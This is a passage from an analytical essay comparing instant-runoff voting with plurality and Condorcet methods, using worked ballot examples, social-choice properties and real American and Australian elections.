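| Full ranking possible | 110 | 38 | 35% | 47.7% |

Graham-Squire and McCune left out American IRV elections in which a candidate had a majority of first preferences, and they estimate there were at least 100 such elections. Including them would lower the overall rate from 52 percent to about a third or less.

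The most extreme case is the 2010 election for the District 10 seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. Malia Cohen won with a majority of the continuing ballots, which was 24.3 percent of all ballots. The runner-up had fewer, so the two finalists together held less than 48.6 percent. More than half of the ballots had therefore dropped out of the count before the final round and did not affect the choice between the last two candidates.

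San Francisco let voters rank only three of the more than 20 candidates. A voter who picked three names at random from a list of 21 would have a 27 percent chance of including at least one of two particular finalists. Real voters do better because they tend to pick stronger candidates, but many still used all three rankings on candidates who were eliminated. Some of them may have clearly preferred one finalist to the other but had no space to record it.

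When a ballot limits how many candidates voters can rank, election officials can fix this forced truncation by allowing more rankings. But some voters choose to stop early because they don't care who wins if their favourites lose, or because they find a long list tiring. If many voters are indifferent between the last two candidates, no counting method can find a majority for either.

Judging from the table, the limits may account for roughly a third of the 95 cases. Of the 72 restricted elections, 57 had a winner below half. At the 35 percent rate of the other elections, about 25 would have. The estimate is rough because restricted elections also tend to have more candidates, and a crowded field would probably exhaust more ballots even without a limit.

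Alaska's voters can rank everyone in a general election, which has at most four main candidates. Even so, six of the state's 13 elections in the 2022 data had a winner with less than half the vote. The shortfalls were small, with the lowest winning share at 47.2 percent. Across all the elections that allowed a full ranking, the lowest was 42.2 percent, far above Cohen's share.

In Maine's Second District, Golden's 49.2 percent was also just short of a majority. The 8,253 ballots that left the count in the second round outnumbered his winning margin, so those voters could in principle have changed the result. Poliquin would have needed 5,882 of them, or 71 percent, to win, but only 31 percent of the Bond and Hoar supporters who ranked a finalist preferred him.

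Australia avoids the problem by requiring voters in House of Representatives elections to number every candidate. Every valid ballot therefore reaches one of the finalists, and the winner always has more than half of the valid votes. But part of this majority comes from the rule itself. A Maine voter who disliked both Golden and Poliquin could leave them unranked, while an Australian in the same position must rank one above the other or cast an invalid ballot, which is excluded from the total. Compulsory preferences will do little to reassure someone who doubts that lower preferences show real support.

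The "faux majority" complaint is partly right, because a final-round majority is often less than half of the voters. Graham-Squire and McCune advise supporters of IRV to change how they talk about it. But the complaint fails badly as an argument for the first-preference leader, because a plurality count would have elected someone with less than half of the vote in all 182 elections.

The IRV winner also always finishes with at least as many ballots as the first-preference leader started with. A candidate's total cannot fall before that candidate is eliminated. If the leader loses in the final round, the winner has more ballots than the leader, who has at least as many as at the start. If the leader is eliminated earlier, every remaining candidate, including the eventual winner, has at least as many ballots as the leader at that point.

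Poliquin led on first preferences with 134,184 ballots, but Golden had 142,440 in the final count. In District 10, nobody can have had more than 24.3 percent of first preferences, so a plurality winner would have had no better claim to a majority than Cohen.

A supporter of the first-preference leader can reply that these totals measure different things, because Golden's includes second and third choices. This position is consistent, but it assumes that only first preferences should count, and the missing majorities do not support that assumption.

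### A leader whom most voters rank last

The main argument against electing the first-preference leader is that most voters may prefer every other candidate to the leader. In the 100-ballot election, A leads, but 60 voters rank A last.

A wins a plurality election only because both B and C are running. If either withdrew and voters' preferences stayed the same, the other would win the plurality election against A by 60 to 40. The result therefore depends on how many candidates A's opponents put forward.

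One defence is that A's opponents should have united behind a single candidate, and parties hold primaries partly for this reason. But the 60 voters need to agree in advance on whom to support. If they fail, A wins even though they all like A least, whereas IRV cannot elect a Condorcet loser like A.

This defence also weakens the claim that first preferences show real support. If B's supporters expect A to win and vote for C to stop A, then C's total in a plurality election includes people who prefer B. The plurality count doesn't distinguish these tactical votes from sincere first preferences, whereas IRV at least records second choices as second choices.

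### How often the leader loses

A first-preference leader loses to the runner-up when the runner-up's lead among transferred ballots is larger than the leader's initial lead in first preferences. Exhausted ballots go to neither candidate, so they tend to help whoever is ahead.

| Race | Lead before transfers | Rival's net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2nd District, 2018 | 2,171 | 5,680 | Leader lost |
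| Pierce County executive, 2008 | 26,482 | 30,536 | Leader lost |
| San Francisco, District 7, 2020 | 2,467 | 4,658 | Leader lost |
| Minneapolis, Ward 2, 2021 | 357 | 376 | Leader lost |
| Alaska, US House, 2026 | 16,781 | 8,783 | Leader won |

The figures for Pierce County, San Francisco and Minneapolis come from Graham-Squire and McCune and start when three candidates were left. The Alaska figures are from Newsweek's trial count. In Minneapolis, Robin Wonsley Worlobah overtook Yusra Arab by only 19 votes.

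The table does not show how often first-preference leaders lose. Graham-Squire and McCune chose the Pierce County, San Francisco and Minneapolis elections for other unusual features, and they did not count how many leaders lost across all 182 elections. A leader just short of a majority can lose only if nearly all the transfers go to one rival.

Australia gives a better estimate of how often the first-preference leader loses, because it elects its whole House of Representatives this way at once and valid ballots never exhaust. In the 2013 federal election, the leader lost in 15 of the 150 seats, or 10 percent. American voters often rank fewer candidates, which should make such losses rarer, other things being equal.

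In November 2026, Alaska and Maine used IRV for five statewide or congressional races. The first-preference leader won all five, so a plurality count of the same ballots would have elected the same people. Three of the winners had a majority of first preferences, including Troy Jackson in Maine's US Senate race, who had 53.8 percent in the early returns in Hutchinson (2026), *Initial results from Maine’s November 2026 RCV elections*. The other two, Begich and LePage, won after officials counted lower preferences.

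## The case for the survivor of the eliminations

Supporters of IRV argue that leading on first preferences should not be enough to win, since most voters may rank the leader last. Against defenders of the Condorcet winner, they argue that first preferences still matter and that a candidate should not win just for being almost everyone's second choice.

Some Condorcet supporters agree with IRV's supporters that IRV is better than plurality. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics who would rather elect the Condorcet winner, told a Vermont House committee in *An Improvement to Ranked-Choice Voting* that ranked-choice voting is a great improvement on plurality. His example is the 100-ballot election with B and C exchanged. People like Maskin are harder for IRV's supporters to answer than defenders of plurality are.

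### Comparative support and a mandate

Morton thinks that because an election gives the whole office to one winner, the count should balance how voters compare the candidates with each other against whether enough voters place the winner high on their ballots. Morton calls the second consideration a mandate. Morton concedes that if the purpose of an election were to rank all the candidates, it would be almost irresistible to put the Condorcet winner on top.

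To win under IRV, a candidate needs enough ballots to stay out of last place in every round and then has to win a pairwise contest against the other finalist. In the 100-ballot election, C has too few first preferences to survive and A loses the final contest, so B is the only candidate who meets both conditions.

Morton traces this aim to Thomas Hare and to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who championed Hare's plan. Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) describes a count that gives first votes priority over second votes, and second over third. Mill also complained that parties had to nominate people to whom no member strongly objected, which meant those with no known opinions beyond the party's slogans. IRV's supporters now make much the same complaint about Condorcet winners.

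But Mill was writing about the whole House of Commons. Under Hare's plan, a candidate would win a seat by collecting a quota of votes from anywhere in the country, equal to the number of voters divided by the number of seats. Each member would then represent a "unanimous constituency" of people who had chosen that member. With one seat, the quota would be the entire electorate. Giving priority to first preferences makes good sense when it matches voters with members they want, but there is less reason to do so when all the voters have to share one winner.

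FairVote's *Instant Runoff Voting* (about 2007) applies the idea to single offices. It requires a winner to have "core support", which at a minimum means being one voter's first choice. It adds that a significant number of voters should rank the winner first, because this matters for leading and representing people effectively. That is partly a factual claim about how well different winners govern, and FairVote gives no evidence for it.

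Alec Slatky made a related argument for FairVote in 2010, in *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems*. A candidate can beat every rival without being liked, Slatky argues, because voters may dislike the rivals more. Slatky imagines a liberal and a conservative with 40 to 50 percent of the vote each, and a moderate with 10 to 15 percent who is everyone else's second choice. The moderate is the Condorcet winner unless one of the others has a majority. Slatky suggests that the 80 to 90 percent who lean to one side would prefer that their own candidate had some chance.

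Whether voters are better off under IRV or a Condorcet rule depends on how much they like the moderate. Suppose a liberal voter thinks the liberal and the conservative are equally likely to win under IRV. IRV gives this voter an even chance of the best or the worst result, while a Condorcet rule elects the moderate for certain. The voter is better off under IRV only if they place the moderate less than halfway up from worst to best. Ranked ballots don't record how much voters like each candidate, so Slatky could be right about one electorate and wrong about another that cast identical ballots.

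Dennis (2008), in *Why I Prefer IRV to Condorcet*, worries about candidates who win by avoiding attention. Suppose 49 voters rank A > C > B, 48 rank B > C > A, two rank C > A > B and one ranks C > B > A. C beats A by 51 to 49 and B by 52 to 48, but has only three first preferences, so IRV eliminates C and A wins. Perhaps the supporters of A and B put C second only because they know nothing bad about C.

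This is a reasonable worry, but under a Condorcet rule C would be a serious threat, so A and B would have a strong reason to find out about C and tell the voters. C's victory also depends on people ranking someone they know nothing about. If just three of B's supporters left C off their ballots, A would beat C by 49 to 48 and become the Condorcet winner.

### A Condorcet winner whom nobody ranks first

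Morton considers an extreme case with four candidates:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | A > C > B > D |
| 35 | B > C > D > A |
| 25 | D > C > B > A |

C beats A by 60 to 40, B by 65 to 35 and D by 75 to 25, so C is the Condorcet winner even though no voter ranks C first. IRV eliminates C first and then D, whose 25 ballots skip C and go to B. B then beats A in the final round by 60 to 40.

Morton thinks it is at least defensible to pass over a candidate whom no voter ranks first. Morton adds that if these voters were filling three seats in proportion to their support, nobody would find it strange for A, B and D to win them.

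The example proves that the Condorcet criterion applies even to candidates with no first preferences. Any rule that meets the criterion must elect C here. So anyone who accepts FairVote's minimum condition must reject the criterion as a universal requirement, however rare such elections are.

C may still be a good choice. The ballots would look the same whether all 100 voters thought C almost as good as their favourite or barely better than the next name down.

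The example in which C has no first preferences also gives little support to IRV in particular. A rule could elect the Condorcet winner if that candidate had at least a tenth of first preferences, and use IRV otherwise. This rule would reject C in that example but elect C in the original 100-ballot election, where C had 25 first preferences. Defending IRV's choice of B in the original election requires a reason to think that 25 percent is too few, which the example does not provide.

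The Condorcet winners who lost in Burlington and Alaska look more like the C with 25 than the C with none. In Burlington in 2009, Andy Montroll had 22 percent of first choices, and 29 percent when three candidates remained, by Slatky's figures. In Alaska's special election of August 2022, Nick Begich had 28.5 percent, according to Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*. (A real candidate can usually count on at least one first preference, their own.)

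### How other candidates change the mandate

If D drops out of Morton's example, the ballots become identical to those in the 100-ballot election, and C has 25 first preferences instead of none. No voter has changed their mind about A, B or C. The size of C's mandate therefore depends on whether D is running, even though D loses to C by 75 to 25.

A candidate like D can also change the winner. In the version of the 100-ballot election that C wins under IRV, suppose D enters and 25 of C's 31 supporters rank D first and C second. The other six rank C > B > D > A, A's supporters rank A > C > B > D, and B's supporters rank B > C > D > A.

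| | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| A's first preferences | 40 | 40 |
| B's first preferences | 29 | 29 |
| C's first preferences | 31 | 6 |
| D's first preferences | – | 25 |
| IRV winner | C | B |

With D in the race, C goes out first and C's six ballots go to B. D goes out next, D's ballots also go to B, and B beats A by 60 to 40. C still beats all three rivals head to head. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), which sets out one Condorcet rule, explains why the criterion matters by noting that a Condorcet winner remains one when other candidates withdraw. A new candidate can end that status only by beating or tying the Condorcet winner head to head.

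IRV has no fixed standard for a mandate either. In one of the earlier examples W wins with 20 percent of first preferences, and in another C is eliminated with 33 percent. Morton could reply that transferred ballots also count toward a mandate, and that W had 35 percent by the second round. A mandate would then mean being the best remaining choice of more voters than the last-placed candidate. This is coherent, but quite different from the simple idea that many voters should rank the winner high. In Morton's example all 100 voters rank C in their top two, while 65 of them rank B, the IRV winner, third.

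Morton also argues that a candidate's status as Condorcet winner can be unstable. If 16 of D's 25 supporters ranked B above C, B would beat C by 51 to 49 and become the Condorcet winner, but the IRV count would stay the same. But 16 voters in 100 is a large change, and in the 100-ballot election just six of B's voters can change the IRV winner by moving C into first place. Morton's own analysis of close three-way races shows that small changes in the sizes of the three groups can make any of the candidates the IRV winner. Instability therefore seems a poor reason to prefer IRV.

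### Later-no-harm

IRV's supporters have a stronger argument in later-no-harm, the guarantee that ranking an additional candidate lower on a ballot cannot hurt anyone the voter ranked above. Woodall (1994) explains why IRV meets it in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*.

Suppose a voter adds Y to the end of a ballot. Officials read Y's name only after they have eliminated everyone listed above Y. Until then, the ballot counts for the same candidates as it would have without Y, so the totals and eliminations are the same. Adding Y therefore cannot hurt any candidate listed above Y.

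The same reasoning shows that adding Y cannot help the earlier candidates, a property Woodall calls later-no-help.

No rule that meets the Condorcet criterion can also guarantee later-no-harm. Woodall (1996), in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, builds the proof on an election like this one, with 15 voters:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A only |
| 3 | B only |
| 3 | C only |
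| 2 | A > C > B |
| 2 | B > A > C |
| 2 | C > B > A |

B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 7 to 5. This is a cycle, so the Condorcet criterion allows any of the three to win. Suppose the rule elects A.

If the three voters who ranked only A complete their ballots as A > B > C, B gains three votes against C and now wins that contest by 8 to 7. B still beats A by 7 to 5, so B becomes the Condorcet winner and the rule must elect B. By naming a second choice, the three voters have made their favourite lose.

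The same problem arises if the rule elects B or C in the original election. If it elects B, the voters who ranked only B can make C the Condorcet winner by adding C and then A to their ballots. If it elects C, the voters who ranked only C can make A the Condorcet winner by adding A and then B. Drawing lots doesn't avoid the problem, because some candidate who had a chance of winning would have none once that candidate's supporters added their later choices.

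Theorists disagree about how much later-no-harm matters. Woodall reports that most supporters of IRV's multi-seat version consider the criterion very important, but that the philosopher Michael Dummett called it "quite unreasonable". Dummett's objection is understandable. The three voters who completed their ballots gave officials relevant new information, that they prefer B to C, and this turned a cycle into a clear win for B. Under later-no-harm, officials cannot use that information against A. But voters may be less willing to give such information if it can defeat their favourite.

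Plurality also guarantees later-no-harm, because it ignores every preference after the first. But IRV combines both guarantees about later preferences with the mutual majority property, which Woodall considers by far the most important of the properties in the 1996 article. Plurality lacks that property, and Condorcet rules cannot have either guarantee. This is probably the best single argument for IRV over both alternatives.

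Stensholt (2002) observes in *Nonmonotonicity in AV* that IRV can avoid elections in which extra support makes a candidate lose only by giving up some of the protection for earlier preferences. Woodall would accept this. Woodall's 1996 article proposes a rule called Descending Acquiescing Coalitions, which gives up later-no-harm and gains five properties that IRV lacks. Like IRV, this rule does not always elect the Condorcet winner, so one can reject later-no-harm without accepting the Condorcet criterion.

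### Independence of clones

Suppose 15 voters support X and 14 support Z, so X wins. Then Y, whose views are almost the same as X's, joins the race. Ten of X's supporters rank Y first and X second, and the other five rank X first and Y second. In a plurality election, Z now wins with 14 votes to Y's ten and X's five. IRV eliminates X, and Y beats Z 15 to 14. The winner has changed from X to Y, but the same 15 voters still get a candidate they like.

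X and Y are clones in the sense that Woodall takes from the economist Nicolaus Tideman: every ballot that lists one of them lists both, next to each other in either order. A rule is independent of clones if replacing one candidate with a group of clones never changes whether that side wins, or which of the other candidates wins if it doesn't. IRV meets this condition, and the proof treats the clones as one candidate:

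- When a clone goes out while others survive, all of that clone's ballots move to another clone. The group's combined total does not change.
- An outside candidate goes out only with fewer votes than every surviving clone and every other outsider. That candidate also has fewer votes than the whole group, and would have gone out next if the group had been one person.
- The last clone holds all of the group's ballots, and so goes out only if a single candidate in the group's place would have.

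The definition of clones is strict, so X and Y are not clones if the five voters who prefer X rank nobody else. Those voters' ballots exhaust when X is eliminated, and Z beats Y by 14 to 10. Woodall uses these numbers to show that similar candidates can still hurt each other under IRV. In the table above, D is not a clone of C because some voters, including A's supporters, rank B between them. If every voter had ranked D next to C, one of the two would have won.

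Independence of clones is a strong argument against plurality but a weak one against Condorcet rules, because pairwise contests don't split votes. If X's five supporters rank Y second, Y beats X by 10 to 5 and Z by 15 to 14, so Y is also the Condorcet winner. More generally, an outsider who beats one clone beats them all by the same margin. If a Condorcet winner is replaced by clones, each clone beats every outsider, and the only remaining problem is to choose among the clones.

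Woodall mentions a rule that deals with this by using IRV to choose from the smallest group of candidates who all beat everyone outside it. It always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, though Woodall calls it a moot point whether the rule is better than IRV alone.

### The runner-up's supporters

Later-no-harm disadvantages the people who voted for the runner-up. In the 100-ballot election, officials never read the second choices of A's 40 supporters, who end up with B, whom they like least. Officials do count the second choices of C's supporters. Morton shows that the result of any IRV election stays the same if officials delete everything below the first finalist on each ballot. Ignoring these rankings does not hurt the winner's supporters, who get their favourite, but the runner-up's supporters lose theirs and have no say between the other candidates.

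Hyman and colleagues, two of whom worked at FairVote, argue that leaving these voters out can be fair. They describe IRV as a series of pairwise contests that do not all use the same ballots. They list the candidates in the order IRV places them, here B, A, C. For each pair, they then leave out any voter who prefers another candidate to both, if that candidate placed above the lower of the two.

| Contest | All ballots | Ballots IRV uses |
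|---|---|---|
| B against A | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| A against C | 40–60 | 40–25 |
| B against C | 35–65 | 35–25 |

C's supporters help decide between A and B because C finishes below both, but A's supporters do not help decide between B and C because A finishes above C. Hyman and colleagues justify this difference by appealing to freedom of association. A party's members can choose their nominee without help from people who support another party. Likewise, A's supporters have their own candidate and need not choose between B and C.

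The comparison works best if B and C belong to the same party and are competing to represent it. But in a general election, A's supporters will have to live under whoever wins, so they have a greater stake in the choice between B and C than outsiders have in a party's primary. The method is also circular as a defence of IRV, because IRV's own order of finish determines whose ballots to leave out. Hyman and colleagues prove that IRV is the only rule that meets their condition, so the condition describes what an IRV supporter values without giving an independent reason to value it. They accept that whether the exclusion is appropriate depends on the politics of the election, which ballots alone cannot show.

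### Commitment or compromise

Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether Condorcet winners tend to be respected moderates or people who avoided taking a position. The rest is about what an election is for. In *Condorcet Voting*, Foley and Maskin (2025) list as a democratic principle that a happy medium is better than either of two warring extremes. Slatky disagrees, arguing that voters sometimes want a leader who will move the centre, such as Franklin Roosevelt or Ronald Reagan.

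*Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) suggests using computer simulations to find out which criteria lead to the best winners. But a simulation needs a definition of "best". If it scores candidates by how close they are to the average voter, it gives no extra credit for committed supporters, so someone who shares Morton's view of a mandate would reject the scoring before seeing the results.

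Even complete information about the voters might not settle who should win. Suppose interviews with all 100 voters in the original election showed that C's 25 supporters are enthusiastic and the other 75 find C acceptable. Someone who thinks an officeholder needs a larger committed following could still choose B, who has 35 first preferences and a majority over A, while someone who thinks the 65 voters who prefer C to B should decide the result would choose C.

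## The case for the Condorcet winner

In the 100-ballot election, 65 voters prefer C to B and 35 prefer B to C, yet IRV elects B. Supporters of the Condorcet winner object that this overrules the larger group in favour of the smaller one.

The same 60 voters who prefer B to A also prefer C to A. B's majority over A, the natural defence of B, is therefore a reason to reject A but not to choose B over C. Only the contest between B and C separates them, and C wins it.

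If A had not run, C would have beaten B by 65 to 35, and hardly anyone would say that B deserved the office. A's entry changes the IRV winner from C to B, even though A would lose to either of them head to head and no voter has changed their mind about B and C. IRV's supporters criticize plurality for this same kind of spoiler.

Majority rule ignores the strength of preferences in a two-candidate race, so C would beat B there even if the 65 preferred C only slightly. Anyone who accepts that result but objects that the preference is too weak for C to win when A is also on the ballot needs to explain why A's presence makes strength matter.

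*The Performance of Instant Runoff Voting in Burlington Vermont*, a set of slides submitted to Vermont legislators, states the principle as a rule that if more voters rank A over B than B over A, then B must not win. No voting method can always obey this rule, because in a cycle every candidate loses to someone, so nobody could be elected. The Condorcet criterion applies only when one candidate beats every other head-to-head, so a method can always satisfy it.

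### Condorcet, Dodgson and Nanson

The criticism of IRV is older than its use in elections. According to E. J. Nanson, a mathematician in Melbourne, the method was mentioned by Condorcet "only to be condemned". Accounts of IRV usually date Condorcet's comment to 1788, the year of his essay *On the Constitution and the Functions of Provincial Assemblies*, which has a section on elections.

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, took up the problem in the 1870s. His *A Discussion of the Various Methods of Elections* reviews the known procedures and tries to show that each can produce the wrong result. In *A Method of Taking Votes*, he considers an ordinance that gives the election to the candidate with "the greatest number of votes", a phrase later disputed in Alaska. Dodgson thought that a candidate who beats every other in pairs would satisfy the ordinance,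 because anyone who preferred another candidate could ask for a vote between the two and would lose it. He thought that electing a candidate would not satisfy the ordinance if a majority was known to prefer someone else. He also saw that majorities could form a cycle.

Nanson gave the argument in full in *Methods of Election* (1882). He writes that the purpose of an election is to choose "if possible" the candidate whom a majority thinks most fit, so a method must never produce a result contrary to the majority's wishes. He tests the methods then in use against this condition, and all of them fail.

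Nanson's runoff example is a small version of the 100-ballot election. Of 12 voters, five rank A > C > B, four rank B > C > A and three rank C > B > A. A runoff between the top two excludes C, and B beats A by 7 to 5. But C would have beaten A by 7 to 5 and B by 8 to 4.

Nanson argues that the runoff excludes the wrong candidate. Seven of the 12 voters rank A last, so A should be eliminated first. All 12 voters then have a right to choose between B and C, including the five who supported A, who never get that choice under IRV.

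With more candidates the error can be larger. Nanson pointed out that IRV might exclude the best candidates one after another until only the worst two were left. Four candidates are enough to show how this happens:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 42 | S > P > Q > R |
| 32 | R > P > Q > S |
| 16 | Q > P > R > S |
| 10 | P > Q > R > S |

P beats every other candidate head-to-head, Q beats R and S, and R beats only S. IRV eliminates P, who has ten votes, and then Q, who has 26. R then beats S by 58 to 42. R wins even though 68 of the 100 voters prefer P to R and 68 prefer Q to R.

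Nanson called IRV a great improvement on plurality because it can never elect the worst candidate, and recommended it for political elections because it is simple. He also conceded that under IRV a voter cannot help a favourite by putting a strong rival last. This is because IRV ignores a voter's lower preferences until the favourite is eliminated, which is also why it satisfies later-no-harm.

### Maskin and Foley's version

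Eric Maskin and Edward Foley, a law professor, brought the argument into the American debate after Alaska's special election of August 2022. Mary Peltola won that election under IRV. However, according to *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022), 87,859 voters preferred Nick Begich to her, while 79,451 preferred her to Begich.

In their Washington Post column *Alaska's ranked-choice voting is flawed. But there's an easy fix*, Maskin and Foley (2022) propose keeping the ranked ballots and the rounds and changing only the rule for who is eliminated in each round. They present this as a small adjustment to IRV. A state that has just adopted ranked ballots is more likely to accept such an adjustment than a new voting system.

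Their case also draws on the "happy medium" principle in their later work. When voters and candidates line up from left to right and voters prefer whoever is closest, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite. But the majority argument would be just as strong if C were an extremist whom 65 voters preferred to B.

### Counting by town

Pairwise counting also has a practical advantage. Each town can count how many of its ballots rank each candidate above each of the others, and the state can add up the towns' counts. Three candidates require six counts, and ten require 90. According to the Vermont slides, anyone could then check the statewide totals against the local ones, recounts would be easier, and voters would usually know the result on election night.

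Officials can find the Condorcet winner, if one exists, by adding up the towns' pairwise tables. This answers the complaint that ranked ballots require them to bring all the rankings together first. It probably wouldn't satisfy the Maine justices, though, since they defined a vote as a single choice that a town counts once, and a pairwise table records several comparisons from the same ballot.

### Minneapolis Ward 2

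The main objection to the Condorcet criterion is that there may be no Condorcet winner. *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021) describes an election without one. The five candidates included Yusra Arab, a Democrat, Cam Gordon, the Green incumbent, and Robin Wonsley Worlobah, a democratic socialist. Each of these three beat Tom Anderson and Guy Gaskin head to head, but the three formed a cycle, in which each beat one of the other two and lost to the other.

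| Contest | For the winner | For the loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab beat Gordon | 4,324 | 4,099 | 225 |
| Gordon beat Worlobah | 3,708 | 3,635 | 73 |
| Worlobah beat Arab | 4,056 | 4,037 | 19 |

Worlobah led narrowly on first preferences but fell behind Arab after Anderson and Gaskin were eliminated. IRV then eliminated Gordon, and Worlobah beat Arab in the final round.

Whoever won would have lost a head-to-head comparison with another candidate. Gordon's supporters could cite the 73-vote margin over Worlobah and say that the result went against the voters' preference. If Gordon had won, Arab's supporters could have made the same complaint, citing Arab's 225-vote margin over Gordon.

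The cycle may not reflect what the voters thought. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) warns that Minneapolis voters could rank only three of the five candidates, and that the cycle might disappear if they had been able to rank them all. At least 8,423 ballots ranked Arab or Gordon, but only 7,343 ranked Gordon or Worlobah, so more than 1,000 voters expressed a preference between Arab and Gordon but none between Gordon and Worlobah, where the margin was 73 votes. Some had run out of rankings, while others may have chosen to stop.

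(The same totals show that pairwise majorities can have the weakness of final-round majorities. Gordon beat Worlobah with the support of at most 44 percent of the voters who ranked any of the three.)

Oakland's 2022 election for a school board seat is a cleaner case, because there were three candidates and voters could rank them all. Todd and Volić (2026) report in *BallotRank* that Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The Minneapolis and Oakland elections are the only two without a Condorcet winner in their collection of 538 American ranked elections.

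So cycles occur in public elections, and a law that relies on pairwise contests needs a rule for resolving them. But they are a weak reason to prefer IRV. In Minneapolis, IRV elected a candidate who lost the pairwise contest with Gordon, and Graham-Squire and McCune note that Gordon would have won if Arab had not run. The same problem affects any method that uses majority rule when two candidates are left. In a three-way cycle, removing the candidate whom the winner beat always elects the one who beat the winner.

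A cycle in one election, such as the one in Minneapolis, also doesn't weaken the majority's claim in another. When no candidate beats all the others, majority preferences leave the choice open. They settle it in the 100-ballot election, where C beats B by 65 to 35.

When no candidate beats every other, majority preferences can still narrow the field. Nanson argued that the winner should come from the smallest group whose members each beat every candidate outside it. He thought nobody could prove that electing any member of this group was an error. In Minneapolis the group is Arab, Gordon and Worlobah.

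### Choosing a winner from a cycle

A completion rule decides who wins when there is no Condorcet winner. One of the simplest is minimax, which elects the candidate whose largest pairwise defeat is smaller than any other candidate's. A Condorcet winner has no pairwise defeats and so always wins under minimax. *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington, 2018) recommends minimax for electing a chief executive.

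In Minneapolis, Arab's only defeat among the three was by 19 votes, Worlobah's by 73 and Gordon's by 225. Minimax elects Arab, who would have needed the fewest extra ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Twenty more voters ranking Arab first would have been enough, while Worlobah would have needed 74 and Gordon 226.

But some theorists measure a defeat by the number of votes against the loser instead of by the margin. Arab then has 4,056 votes against, Gordon 4,324 and Worlobah 3,708, so Worlobah wins. The two versions agree when every voter ranks everyone. They disagree here because fewer voters expressed a preference between Gordon and Worlobah. Darlington prefers margins. Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the minimax winner, which fits the votes-against version, though Arab would win by the margins they print.

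A law would therefore have to define minimax precisely before the election, and a seat could depend on the definition, which is a real drawback of Condorcet methods. Few voters would have an opinion on how to measure a defeat until they saw which candidate each measure helped.

Minimax can also elect a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, which IRV never does. Suppose 99 voters divide equally among A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. A fourth candidate, D, is ranked first on 16 ballots of each kind and last on the other 17. A, B and C each lose one contest by 66 to 33. D loses all three contests, but only by 51 to 48, so minimax elects D.

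Darlington accepts that minimax has such anomalies but argues that they don't matter much, and reports that minimax easily won five kinds of computer simulation designed to test how well methods pick the best candidate. D is only four ballots short of being the Condorcet winner. Someone who finds the result unacceptable can limit minimax to Nanson's smallest group, which excludes D.

Theorists have proposed many other completion rules, and the best-known ones often choose the same winner. Todd and Volić compared minimax with the Schulze method and ranked pairs in 16 real elections without a Condorcet winner, 14 of them Scottish. All three methods chose the same winner in every election except two with ties. BallotRank, Todd and Volić's own method, adapts an algorithm for ranking web pages and chose a different winner in eight of the 16.

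### Eliminating by Borda score

A place that already uses IRV can keep its elimination rounds and still guarantee electing a Condorcet winner if there is one. IRV fails to elect that candidate only when it eliminates them before the final round, so the solution is to change the test for elimination. A Condorcet winner remains one as other candidates drop out, so it is enough to prove that the new test never eliminates a Condorcet winner in any single round.

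One such test uses the Borda score, named after Condorcet's rival. With n candidates, a first place is worth n − 1 points, and each lower place is worth one point less than the place above it. With three candidates, the places are worth two, one and zero points.

| | Points from first places | Points from second places | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 25 | 95 |
| C | 50 | 75 | 125 |

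In the 100-ballot election, A has the lowest score and is eliminated, even though A has the most first preferences. C then beats B 65 to 35.

The proof starts from the fact that a ballot gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them. A candidate's score is therefore the sum of their row in the pairwise table. C's 125, for instance, is 60 votes against A plus 65 against B. Now let there be V voters, all of whom rank all n candidates:

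- Each pairwise contest shares out V votes, and there are n(n − 1)/2 contests. The average score is therefore V(n − 1)/2.
- A Condorcet winner gets more than V/2 votes in each of n − 1 contests, so their score is above V(n − 1)/2.
- The lowest score cannot be above the average, so it belongs to someone else.

Nanson proved this for three candidates in 1882 and then for any number. His method is faster because each round removes every candidate whose Borda score is at or below the average. In the 100-ballot election the average is 100, so A and B are both eliminated in the first round and C wins.

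Borda elimination differs from a plain Borda count, which elects the candidate with the highest score. In the earlier example with 51 ballots of A > B > C and 49 of B > C > A, the plain count elects B. Borda elimination removes C, who has the lowest score with 49 points, and A then beats B by 51 to 49.

Removing only the lowest candidate in each round is known as Baldwin's method, after a member of the committee that introduced it at the University of Melbourne. The university's Senate had recently adopted IRV when Nanson wrote, but in 1925 a conference of university bodies chose Nanson's system instead. *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election* (Baldwin, 1926) describes the new rules and their first use that December, in elections for two bodies. One election had six candidates and 1,550 ballots, and the other had nine candidates and 688 ballots. About a dozen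 people took some 13 hours to process the ballots, including a third of that time opening envelopes and checking names. Baldwin thought the method practical for up to ten candidates. Computers have since removed most of the labour, though a full recount by hand would still be slower than under IRV.

Maskin and Foley's "easy fix" is the same method under the name Total Vote Runoff. Foley explains on Election Law Blog that a candidate's "total votes" are equivalent to a Borda score. The name is a fair description, since the score adds up a candidate's votes in all the pairwise contests. Baldwin had made much the same point, insisting that the system used the ballot only to find which of each pair a voter preferred and did not award marks.

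### Partial ballots

The proof assumes complete rankings. If a voter ranks only A, officials have to decide how many points B and C receive. For such ballots in three-candidate elections, McCune and Wilson use three treatments, giving each unranked candidate no points, half a point or one point. The guarantee can hold under one treatment and fail under another.

Suppose 100 voters cast these ballots:

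| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 21 | A > C > B |
| 19 | A only |
| 21 | B > C > A |
| 19 | B only |
| 11 | C > A > B |
| 9 | C > B > A |

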